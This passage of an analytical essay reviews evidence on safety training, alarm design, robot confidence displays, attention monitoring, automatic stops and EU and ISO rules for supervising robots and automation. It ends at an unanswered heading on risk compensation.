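Uber trained its test operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but the operator in Tempe still spent a third of her last drive looking down. Teaching people about a hazard evidently doesn't guarantee that they will keep watching for it. In several experiments, people who had gone through a simulated accident or an automation failure checked more afterwards, and in two of the experiments they did so a week later. But they mainly learned to watch for the failure they had experienced, and the researchers did not test whether the participants' estimates of the danger became more accurate.

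### Does a virtual accident make people check more?

In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021) tried to reverse the decline in checking that Kim and Ahn had seen in their three-student pilot. All 32 participants were construction or engineering students at Texas A&M University. Half had worked on a construction site, all for less than five years.

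Each student watched a safety video and practised without hazards. They then did the same kind of sweeping task as in the pilot, while a street-sweeping vehicle approached from behind and trucks passed in the next lane. The researchers told the students to pay attention to the vehicles, and an eye tracker recorded whether they looked at the street-sweeping vehicle each time it approached.

Once a student had ignored more than 11 approaches, the sweeper kept coming and ran them over unless they moved out of the way. After about 15 minutes, a truck also backed into the student's lane. An accident ended the session, which otherwise lasted about 20 minutes. Everyone repeated the task a week later.

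| | Accident in week one (24 students) | No accident in week one (8 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches checked in week one | 38% | 71% |
| Approaches checked in week two | 70% | 78% |
| Standardised change (Cohen's *d*) | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Students who had an accident in week two | 10 | 6 |

A standardised change of 1.22 is large, but the two groups are not a fair comparison because students ended up in the accident group through their own inattention. Some of them had probably checked less than usual that day and would have improved anyway. Chance can't explain the whole improvement, though, because it would also have lowered the attentive students' rate and left the overall average about the same. The average for all 32 students instead rose from about 46% to 72%.

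The accident may have caused this rise, but practice at sweeping may have too, because it leaves students more attention for the vehicles. Comparing them with the eight attentive students doesn't show which explanation is right, because those eight had much less room to improve. A better experiment would wait until a student's checking lapsed, then randomly assign that student either to have the accident or to have the session end without one.

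Students who had had an accident still became less vigilant during the second session, letting the sweeper come closer and closer before they looked round. Their vigilance declined about a third more slowly than that of students who had not had an accident. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.048), because the analysis treated 690 checks as independent when they came from about 31 people.

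Six of the eight attentive students had an accident in week two, although they checked the sweeper on 78% of its approaches. A session had roughly 30 approaches, so they would have ignored about seven on average, too few to trigger the sweeper. Many of those accidents probably involved the truck, so checking often for one vehicle may have given little protection from another.

Trainees also can't learn from a virtual accident how often real ones happen. In the simulation, the sweeper ran over people who ignored it, so the students were right to check more often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might not carry over to a real construction site or last beyond a week.

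### Did construction workers respond in the same way?

In the follow-up to the 2021 study, *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses*, Kim, Grégoire and colleagues (2023) recruited 35 people who worked on foot at large American construction projects. They appear to be the same workers whose boredom susceptibility Kim's group had studied, few of whom had long experience. San Saba News' *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* mistakenly describes the participants in the 2021 study as workers.

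Of the 31 workers who completed both sessions, 20 had the sweeper accident in the first. A week later, the share of approaches those 20 workers checked had risen by about 62 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50 to 74). Their delay in looking round after the alarm began also stopped increasing. The other 11 workers' checking rate did not change significantly.

This rise is about twice as large as the students', but it doesn't show that experience makes people respond better to the training, because the two experiments used different rules for triggering the accident. Another weakness, shared with the first experiment, is that the researchers did not randomly assign which workers had an accident.

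Kim and colleagues recognised that the students might simply have learned to watch a vehicle that could hit them. To see whether the workers' brains also responded differently to the alarm itself, they recorded electrical activity from the scalp before the first session and after the second. In each recording, the workers heard a reversing alarm and a control sound 200 times each. The researchers had made the control sound by altering the alarm until it resembled white noise.

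Nineteen workers had usable recordings. Before the training, their brains responded more strongly to the control sound than to the alarm between 540 and 660 milliseconds after each sound began. After the training, this difference was significantly smaller (p = 0.036) and no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues concluded that a single experience could undo months or years of habituation.

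That conclusion is much too strong. The study had no untrained group, so the difference might have shrunk without any accident. Of the three time windows analysed, only this one changed significantly across all 19 workers, so the result could easily be chance. And because the two sounds differ acoustically, the weaker response to the alarm at the start may not have come from years on construction sites.

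The recordings also can't show that the change lasted a week. The researchers made the second recording right after another sweeping session, in which a truck backed towards the workers about 20 minutes in. Some workers may have had a virtual accident shortly before the researchers measured their response to the alarm.

### Can people learn to check automation by seeing it fail?

A supervisor is more likely to face a fault that the software misses than a vehicle coming from behind. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by looking up tank levels,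 gas flows and other readings.

The students first spent a day learning to diagnose faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the software and were warned that it could fail. Half of them then saw it miss two of ten faults in training, while the others saw it handle all ten correctly. In a 100-minute test later that day, the software missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

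| | Saw missed faults in training | Only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute when no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups had only about 11 people each, but the difference at the first missed fault is so large that it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Experiencing failure taught the students more than a warning did. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well, so one failure during the test seems to have taught them the same lesson. The main benefit of the training may therefore be that supervisors see their first failure where it can't hurt anyone.

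The training did not help with a new kind of failure. The students who had seen missed faults were just as likely as the others to accept the wrong diagnosis. This was a reasonable mistake, because they had accurately learned which part of the software was unreliable in training, and every diagnosis they had seen there was correct.

Bahner and colleagues summarise a related experiment in which the software gave wrong diagnoses during training. People then checked its diagnoses more carefully, but did not look up more readings when there was no alarm. Training should therefore include a failure of each function the supervisor relies on. For a robot cell, that could mean an interlock that doesn't stop the arm, a sensor that misses a person and a screen that shows the wrong fault.

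The gap can persist for at least a week. In a later experiment, 45 people in three groups trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system. The system worked perfectly for one group, missed faults for another and misdiagnosed faults for the third. In a test a week later, those who had trained with missed faults relied far too much on the system when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

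About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in Bahner's experiment had looked up all the information they needed to reject it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people discount readings that contradict the software, while others look at the readings without taking them in. Trainers who only counted how often supervisors looked at the readings would miss both problems.

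It is unclear how long the benefit lasts once the machine starts working well again. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Failures had stronger effects than reliable operation, as Manzey and colleagues also reported. This suggests that the benefit will survive a few hours of reliable operation. But these experiments lasted only hours or days, and a technician may work for a year between failures.

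Bahner and colleagues used training to reduce the share of students who overlooked the first missed fault from 80% to 18%, but some trained students still overlooked faults. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits this evidence only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

None of these experiments compared novices with experienced supervisors. Experienced supervisors might benefit more from the training because they have seen more runs go well, or less because they trust their own long record more than a simulation.

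### Do safety classes change more than ratings?

In a NIOSH study, Bellanca and colleagues tested whether people judge a hazard differently when the training picture includes a worker, but they did not test whether training works. Two certified trainers collected ratings from 1,232 mineworkers during the refresher classes that US law requires every year. The mineworkers rated one picture of pipes and cables in front of a workshop entrance, with nobody present, and another of a worker using a bucket as a step.

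Newcomers with up to two years in mining rated an accident as more severe when the picture showed a worker than when the scene was empty (odds ratio 2.54, 95% confidence interval 1.90 to 3.40), but also as less likely. Among people with more than 30 years' experience, severity ratings did not differ significantly between the pictures. These veterans rated an accident in the empty scene as more severe than newcomers did, so they may not have needed to see a person to imagine the injury.

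However, the pictures also showed different hazards, so the worker may not have caused the difference. Falling off a bucket could reasonably seem worse than tripping over a cable. Bellanca and colleagues matched the pictures by the safety professionals' ratings, but they used only one pair in the class. They also didn't ask for ratings both before and after the class, so the study doesn't show that the class changed anyone's judgement.

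A French occupational health service had construction employees spend 7 to 10 minutes moving around a virtual site and answering questions about its hazards. A wrong answer caused a simulated accident, such as a truck backing over them, and the software then showed the correct action. *Using a Virtual Reality Tool to Provide Primary Prevention Training* (Chamot, Mahieu and colleagues, 2024) compared 378 employees who did this training after a medical visit with 210 who had only the visit.

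Immediately after the training, 73% of the virtual-reality group strongly agreed that they were ready to apply the safety rules, compared with 56% of the others. In the same group, 89% agreed that they felt more effective at preventing accidents, compared with 78% of the others. The two groups attended different centres, and the virtual-reality group was younger (median age 29, compared with 38), so the type of training may not explain all of the difference.

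The training may have raised the employees' confidence without improving their skill, which would have made them more overconfident. Chamot and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because they measured neither skill nor behaviour.

Classes can improve knowledge, but not equally for everyone. Bellanca and colleagues cite a study of OSHA's ten-hour construction course in which workers who found the course less relevant scored lower on the knowledge test. A veteran who has heard the same advice every year might well pay little attention. But the workers who scored badly may have called the course irrelevant because they had not understood it.

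### Can near misses and forecasts provide better feedback?

Virtual accidents and practice failures make people more careful, but to judge danger accurately, they sometimes need to worry less. A better method would show people how their estimates compare with what happens. Weather forecasters learn well this way. None of the training experiments above tested this method with supervisors, so the proposal rests on how people learn in other jobs.

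Near misses may be common enough to provide this feedback. In the earlier example of fifty workers who have about ten injuries a year, twenty near misses per injury would mean about 17 near misses a month. If the plant records 17, a technician who predicted 5 learns within a month that her estimate was too low, and a newcomer who predicted 50 learns that his was too high.

The technician would take far longer to correct her sense of danger from her own record. The plant also needs cameras or sensors to record near misses, since a count based on voluntary reports could fall just because people stop reporting. An accurate forecast of near misses gives a good estimate of injuries only if the ratio of near misses to injuries stays roughly constant.

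A review should also establish whether the technician's skill prevented the injury. The reviewers could ask her to explain the near miss before showing her the recording. This would correct her confidence in her skill as well as her estimate of the danger.

Rare jobs need rehearsal because workers get little practice at them. A technician may load parts every day but clear a particular fault, the task most likely to put her near a stopped robot, only once a year. Kim and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which trainees who experienced an equipment breakage in virtual reality later made safer decisions about operating the equipment than trainees who had not.

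This is some evidence that rehearsal can change decisions, at least in a simulation. Given how specific the lessons were in Bahner's experiment, a technician should probably rehearse each way a stopped robot can restart. She might practise with a part that arrives late, a sensor that she wipes clean and a colleague who presses the start button. If she rehearses only the late part, she may not expect the arm to move when she wipes the sensor.

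### How can training overshoot?

Training can make people too afraid, or afraid of the wrong things. Thomson and colleagues suspected that lessons about rare failures had inflated the helicopter candidates' ratings. Practice with failing automation could have the same effect. The software in Bahner's experiment missed one fault in five during training. If a real system misses one in 1,000, a supervisor who believed the training rate would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 200. Under the earlier formula for the best time between checks, she would check about 14 times as often as she should, and the total cost would be about seven times the minimum.

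The trained students looked up only about a third more readings than the others, so they overreacted much less than the formula predicts. Instructors can also reduce the problem by telling trainees the real failure rate and explaining that the course includes extra failures for practice.

The same virtual accident could correct a veteran's sense of danger but distort a newcomer's. Suppose the Bayesian learner from the earlier example, where the true risk is 1 in 10,000, wrongly counts the virtual accident as a real one.

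| Worker | Estimate before the virtual accident | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with 100 safe approaches | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 100 |
| Veteran with 20,000 safe approaches | 1 in 20,100 | About 1 in 10,050 |

The veteran had put the risk at half its true value, and the accident happens to raise her estimate to almost the right level. The newcomer had already overestimated the risk by a factor of fifty and now overestimates it by a factor of a hundred. The same course could therefore improve one person's judgement and worsen another's. A trainer should first ask for people's estimates and compare them with the plant's records.

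Overestimating danger can be costly for a supervisor who decides when to stop a robot. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 odd movements a year. The chance of injury is 1 in 40,000 for 900 of them, 1 in 10,000 for 90 and 1 in 1,000 for the other 10. If a stop costs 10 and an injury costs 50,000, as before, she should stop the robot when the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 5,000.

| Perceived risk | Stops a year | Cost of stops | Expected cost of injuries | Total |
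|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true risk | 0 | 0 | 2,075 | 2,075 |
| The true risk | 10 | 100 | 1,575 | 1,675 |
| Ten times the true risk | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

With these figures, training that turned a tenfold underestimate into a tenfold overestimate would make the total nearly five times as high. Someone who assigns a much larger cost to an injury might still prefer the extra stops. But the stops can also cause injuries if someone has to enter the cell to restart the robot each time. At the invented rate of 35 injuries per million entries, the 990 extra stops would cause about 0.035 injuries a year, slightly more than the 0.032 they prevent.

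Frightening people can also make them less careful. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Taking the Fear Out of Driver Education* describes a study of 146 students who had been driving for less than five years. Fear-based messages did not reduce risky driving, and a virtual-reality film of a violent collision may have led the students to take more chances. In Kim's experiments, by contrast, the accident followed the participant's own failure to look, so participants could see what to do differently. That may be why their checking improved, but nobody has directly compared the two kinds of accident.

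### Has any of this training prevented injuries?

None of the training experiments above measured injuries. Kim told Construction Dive that accidents are too rare for a company to easily prove that one training programme prevented any. In the invented robot cell, a technician who makes 2,000 entries a year has about a 7% chance of injury each year. Even if training halved that risk, a trial would need about 670 technicians in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most plants are far too small to run such a trial alone, so several companies would have to share their records.

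Bellanca and colleagues cite earlier research in which more engaging safety training, such as demonstration followed by practice, led to greater gains in knowledge and fewer accidents and injuries. This is a good reason to prefer practice to lectures, but the research concerns safety training in general and doesn't show that a supervisor who has practised with a failing robot will stop a real one at the right moment.

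I would start with training that simulates a failure of each safety function, because Bahner and colleagues directly compared people trained this way with people who were only warned, and found that the training had a large effect on whether they noticed a fault the automation missed. I would add monthly forecasts of near misses, mainly because they are inexpensive and can correct both overestimates and underestimates of danger. A plant could test both methods by having engineers introduce a harmless fault several months later and comparing how quickly trained and untrained technicians notice it.

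| Method | Participants | Outcome measured | Size of effect | Longest follow-up | Evidence from real supervision of robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual accident (Kim and colleagues, 2021) | 32 students | Checks of an approaching vehicle | From 38% to 70% after an accident, from 71% to 78% without one | One week | None |
| Virtual accident (Kim and colleagues, 2023) | 31 construction workers | Checks, and brain responses in 19 workers | Checks up about 62 percentage points after an accident | One week for checks | None |
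| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | 23 engineering students | Noticing faults and rejecting a wrong diagnosis | 18% overlooked the first missed fault, against 80%; no effect on wrong diagnoses | Same day | None |
| Training picture with a worker (Bellanca and colleagues) | 1,232 mineworkers | Risk ratings | Newcomers' odds of a higher severity rating 2.5 times as large | None | None |
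| Short virtual-reality course (Chamot and colleagues) | 588 construction employees | Opinions about their own readiness | 73% strongly agreed they were ready, against 56% | None | None |
| Rehearsal of an equipment breakage (Duffy and colleagues) | Trainees | Decisions in a simulation | Safer decisions | – | None |
| Near-miss review and feedback on forecasts | – | – | Not tested in these experiments | – | None |

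## Which interface and machine designs help, and where should safety not rest on the supervisor?

Training helped Bahner's students, but some still overlooked faults. A plant can prevent some of these errors by changing what the supervisor sees and hears, or it can change the machine so that an overlooked fault doesn't hurt anyone. The right change depends on why the supervisor missed the fault, because a clearer screen won't help a technician who has stopped looking at it.

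| Problem | Design | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| She no longer notices the alarm | An alarm that varies in form | A justified belief that most alarms are false |
| She ignores alarms because most are false | Fewer false alarms, or graded alarms | Dangers that the detector misses |
| She doesn't know what the robot will do or where it fails | Displays of planned motion and expected success | Wrong estimates |
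| She has stopped looking | Attention monitoring and prompts | Looking without understanding |
| She can't react in time | Automatic slowing and stopping | Failures of the automatic system |

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a detector sounds an alarm in 99% of dangerous situations (its sensitivity) and in 1% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate), and that 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, signal real danger.

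A technician who works beside this detector will soon learn that most of its alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in a 1995 experiment that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If the technician did the same, she would ignore ten of every eleven alarms.

Ignoring the alarms could be a serious mistake. If one dangerous situation in 100 ends in an injury, the chance of injury when an alarm sounds is about one in 1,100. At the losses used earlier, 10 for a stop and 50,000 for an injury, the supervisor should stop the robot whenever that chance exceeds one in 5,000, so she should respond to every alarm even though most are false.

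| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity, 1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 100% sensitivity, 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 99% sensitivity, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Graded, loud alarm for strong evidence | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Graded, quiet tone for weaker evidence | 19 | 989 | 1.9% |

Detecting every danger would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise it to about half. But with a given sensor, reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangers. A graded alarm avoids some of this trade-off. In the example, the loud alarm is correct almost nine times out of ten. The quiet tone means the chance of injury is slightly below one in 5,000, so the technician should look at the arm when she hears it but needn't stop the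 robot immediately. If she learns to ignore the tone, she will miss 19 of the 100 dangerous situations.

False alarms don't always lead experienced people to ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded late. They had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert sounded. However, controllers can check an alert against the radar screen, whereas a technician with her back to the arm can rely only on the alarm. The controllers' alerts were also right far more often than the detector's, which were right only 9% of the time.

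Varying the form of an alarm is a remedy for sensory habituation, and the best evidence comes from computer warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied people who saw privacy warnings as they installed phone apps. Over three weeks, people heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The benefit lasted longer than a laboratory session, but the warnings did not concern physical danger. A new sound also won't help a technician who hears the alarm but has learned that it is nearly always false.

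### Can people tell what a robot is about to do?

Amazon tested mobile robots in warehouses where people push carts along the same aisles. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combined the results of five small studies of these workers. In one study, 16 workers walked behind and towards a robot whose lights served as turn signals. Some found the lights very useful, but others did not realise they were turn signals.

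The workers also inferred the robot's abilities from the way it moved. After an abrupt stop, one worker concluded that it had good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." But the robot would first have to detect the person, and the worker had no information about what it could detect. A light that came on only when the robot had detected someone might have corrected this mistake, but a turn signal would not have. Workers in these studies wanted robots to indicate when they had detected someone.

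In focus groups with 24 workers, half of whom had experience with an earlier robot, participants wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (about 3 to 4.5 metres) away. That could be hard to arrange, because most walkways in a warehouse that one of the researchers observed were only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide. The studies collected opinions and did not count collisions or near misses, so they can't show whether turn signals make anyone safer. Fraune and Knepper also did not test whether experienced workers read the signals better than new ones.

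Designers can also make the robot's movements less surprising, so that people need less information. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, studied involuntary movements, such as jerking back when a robot arm comes too close. These movements can cause an injury even when the arm is slow enough to be safe. Twenty-nine people solved a quiz on a tablet while an arm approached at 0.25 to 1 metre a second and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two observers coded videos for signs of startle or surprise.

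Kirschner and colleagues used the results to limit the arm's speed according to its distance from the person. In a preliminary test with 11 other people, the limit prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. That is promising for a design that doesn't rely on the person beside the robot, but the test was small and covered only one task.

### Does it help if a robot estimates its own chances?

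The tunnel experiment found that most people prefer a robot that asks for help, but a robot can also estimate its chances of success before it starts. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested such estimates with 155 people online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could let it drive itself, take over or abort the trip. Before some trips, the robot displayed its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this rating on 100 simulations of the trip for some participants and chose it at random for others.

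People who saw an accurate statement had significantly fewer failures than people who saw none, and they took over more when the robot reported low confidence. The published effect size is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test statistic and the number of trips imply about 0.15, which is small. The analysis treated the trips as independent, although each person made about eight.

How well the robot drove mattered much more than whether it reported its confidence. Giving people a competent robot, instead of one that chose half its moves at random, had an effect of about 0.36 on the same scale. Few companies would deploy a robot that bad, so the comparison overstates the benefit of better driving, but a confidence report is clearly a poor substitute for a reliable machine.

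Participants also tended to follow the statement whether or not it was accurate. Jiang and colleagues cite Conlon's work for the claim that novices ignored robots' confidence reports, but this experiment suggests the opposite, and it had no expert group for comparison. Relying too much on a wrong report seems more dangerous than ignoring reports. The stakes were also low. Participants lost 5 bonus points for a failed trip and 3 for an aborted one, so aborting was better than letting the robot continue only if the chance of failure exceeded 60%. We can't tell whether they would have trusted a "good" report if a crash could have injured someone.

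The evidence on trust is weaker. The abstract of the conference version, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), lists increased trust among the benefits, but in the fuller account neither increase was statistically significant. The lack of a clear increase may be a good result, because a report should make people trust the robot more only when it deserves more trust. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related experiment in which supervisors who received two kinds of self-assessment completed more simulated deliveries but trusted the robot only slightly more.

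An estimate made before a trip can also become outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes software that recalculates a robot's confidence whenever the robot's situation differs enough from what it had predicted. The software performed better than simpler methods in a delivery task, but its developers had not yet tested it with human operators. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study with 21 people and a real robot, but gives no results.

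A success rate also leaves out how the robot fails. A robot that puts a vase on a shelf correctly 95 times out of 100 is much more worrying if it drops the vase the other five times than if it stops and waits. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest recordings of robots doing 16 household tasks, with different combinations of success rates and descriptions of failures. People without robotics training used the success rates much as experts would expect and valued the descriptions of failures.

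Sheidlower and colleagues presented real results as the robot's own estimates, so every estimate was accurate. Participants rated recordings and did not have to stop anything. The study is therefore better evidence of what information people want than of whether that information helps them supervise. Because people readily followed random reports in Conlon's experiment, designers should show how often a robot's past estimates were right.

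### Could a humanoid robot estimate the danger itself?

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes that humanoid robots should estimate the chance of an accident from warning signs such as a slipping foot or an unsteady grip. The formula is

*P* = (1 − e^(−*cq*)) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*m* − *b*))),

where *m* is the number of different kinds of warning sign, *q* is how often they occur within a short period, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the designer sets. More kinds of warning sign, or more frequent ones, raise the estimate, and the robot then moves more cautiously.

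Nobody has tested this proposal on people, and Wen demonstrated it only in a simulated fall onto a human. The data are 126 documented events, half of them from online videos, and each falls into one of twelve kinds of accident. Wen did not count the wobbles that ended harmlessly, so the data can't be used to estimate how likely a wobble is to lead to an accident. If a humanoid slips slightly 1,000 times for every fall, a robot that stopped at each slip would have the same problem as the 9% alarm.

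In about 73% of the accidents, at least two warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A supervisor who needs a second to react could see both signs and still be too late, so a robot that is about to fall has to respond without waiting for her.

### Can a machine keep its supervisor attentive?

The camera in Uber's test car recorded its operator looking at her phone but did not alert anyone. Newer cars can track a driver's eyes or hands and prompt a driver who stops paying attention. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested such prompts with 76 drivers on a test track, in a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. The prompts kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag while looking straight at it.

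Explaining the system's limits to drivers did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Similarly, some of the students in Bahner's study looked up all the readings they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Attention monitoring can redirect a supervisor's gaze without correcting a false belief about what the machine will do.

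People can also learn to satisfy an attention monitor. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who had not used Autopilot before and drove a Tesla for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles and usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. They became better at responding before a warning escalated, but a nudge shows only that the driver touched the wheel, so the improvement doesn't mean that they watched the road more carefully.

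The reasoning about how often to check a machine also applies to prompts at the robot cell. In the earlier example, the supervisor of the reliable, high-stakes machine should check it every two hours, and a reminder could help her do so. A prompt every minute would interrupt her other work, and she would soon press the button without looking at the arm. A better prompt would require an answer that she can get only by looking at the arm, such as which part it is holding.

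Real faults are too rare to keep a supervisor interested, so a plant could add artificial ones. Airport scanners do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary luggage and telling the screener afterwards. If engineers added a harmless fault every month, a supervisor who finds one real fault every five years would find about 61 faults in that time. She would get regular feedback on whether her checks work, but might also assume that every fault is a test. This is still a proposal for robot cells and needs a trial.

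### Why should warnings come last?

Engineers who follow ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, reduce risks in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If a risk remains, they add guards and protective devices. They rely on warnings, instructions and training only for the risks that are left.

Warnings work only if people heed them. Suppose a robot jams and, without a safeguard, its arm would restart and hit anyone who reached in. A trapdoor could let four in five jammed parts fall out without anyone entering, and an interlocked gate could stop the arm in 999 of every 1,000 openings. An alert technician heeds a warning light 90% of the time, while one who has grown used to it heeds it 20% of the time. The table shows how many people would be hit per 1,000 such jams, based on these invented figures.

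| Measure | Alert technician | Habituated technician |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light | 100 | 800 |
| Trapdoor | 200 | 200 |
| Interlocked gate | 1 | 1 |
| Trapdoor and gate | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trapdoor and the gate protect both technicians equally, so the plant doesn't need to know which of them has habituated. The trapdoor is useful even though the gate looks very effective on its own, because technicians might disable the gate's interlock to save time but would save none by disabling the trapdoor. If they disable the interlock on one entry in ten, about 101 people are hit with the gate alone, compared with about 20 with both.

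Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation sets out the same order (EUR-Lex, consolidated text of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2026). The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's European workplace safety bulletin, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that warns the supervisor about dangerous situations in which she must intervene, which is sensible when she can't watch every machine.

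### What can an automatic stop do that a supervisor can't?

In speed-and-separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. A simplified version of the standard calculation is

*D* = *h*(*t* + *s*) + *rt* + *b* + *m*.

Here *D* is the smallest safe distance, *h* is the person's speed, *r* is the robot's speed, *t* is the time needed to detect the person and order a stop, and *s* is the time the robot then takes to stop. The distance the robot travels while braking is *b*, and *m* is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

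Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot approaches at 1 metre a second. The robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. The margin is 20 centimetres. The table uses the two human reaction times from Sugimoto's experiment.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| Person with an average reaction time | 0.53 s | 2.2 m |
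| Slow person | 1.42 s | 4.5 m |

A plant that relied on a slow supervisor would need more than four times the distance, and even that would be enough only if she were watching with her finger on the button. If she watches ten robots in turn, no practical distance is enough. Safety should therefore not depend on her when harm can develop before she can notice it and respond. She can still decide whether to restart the robot, change its route or call an engineer, because those decisions can wait.

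The sensor triggers a protective stop, which is automatic, unlike the emergency stop that a person presses. In some designs, the motors stay powered while the controls check that the arm remains still, and the robot continues once the person has left. In others, the robot restarts only after someone presses a reset button outside the fence. The reset button is better if a person could stand where the sensors don't reach.

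Automatic stops also have drawbacks. Fraune and Knepper note that a triggered safety system overrides the smooth motion that designers planned. Warehouse workers were generally comfortable near the robots unless they expected one to stop or reverse quickly. A robot that slows down early could avoid many sudden stops, which would give workers less reason to disable its sensors.

Engineers also have to test the monitoring itself, in the real work cell as well as in simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse, using limits based on standards for collaborative robots. In a separate project on a robot arm for catching space debris, similar software detected faults that the researchers had introduced. Tests on real hardware in that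 project also exposed problems that the simulation had not shown.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new edition includes guidance on speed-and-separation monitoring and on limiting contact force, which ISO had previously published in a separate document. It also has more explicit requirements for the reliability of safety functions and adds cybersecurity requirements. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the same arm can be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. Manufacturers and integrators therefore have to assess the task as well as the robot.

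### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

In Bahner's experiment, most students who received only a warning were unprepared for the first missed fault, so a provider could probably make users aware of automation bias without reducing it much. The duty to ensure that users can understand and stop the system is more likely to help because it affects the design.

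The duty does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

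Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. The amendment moved machinery to a list called Section B, which already included road vehicles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 14 is not among the few articles that cover Section B products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

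EUROGIP gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline and says that the new requirements must reflect those in the AI Act. They could therefore include a similar provision on automation bias, but its wording will not be known until the Commission adopts it. From January 2027, a manufacturer whose robot uses AI to detect people must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, even if the Commission has not yet adopted the new ones.

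### Does protection make people take more risks?

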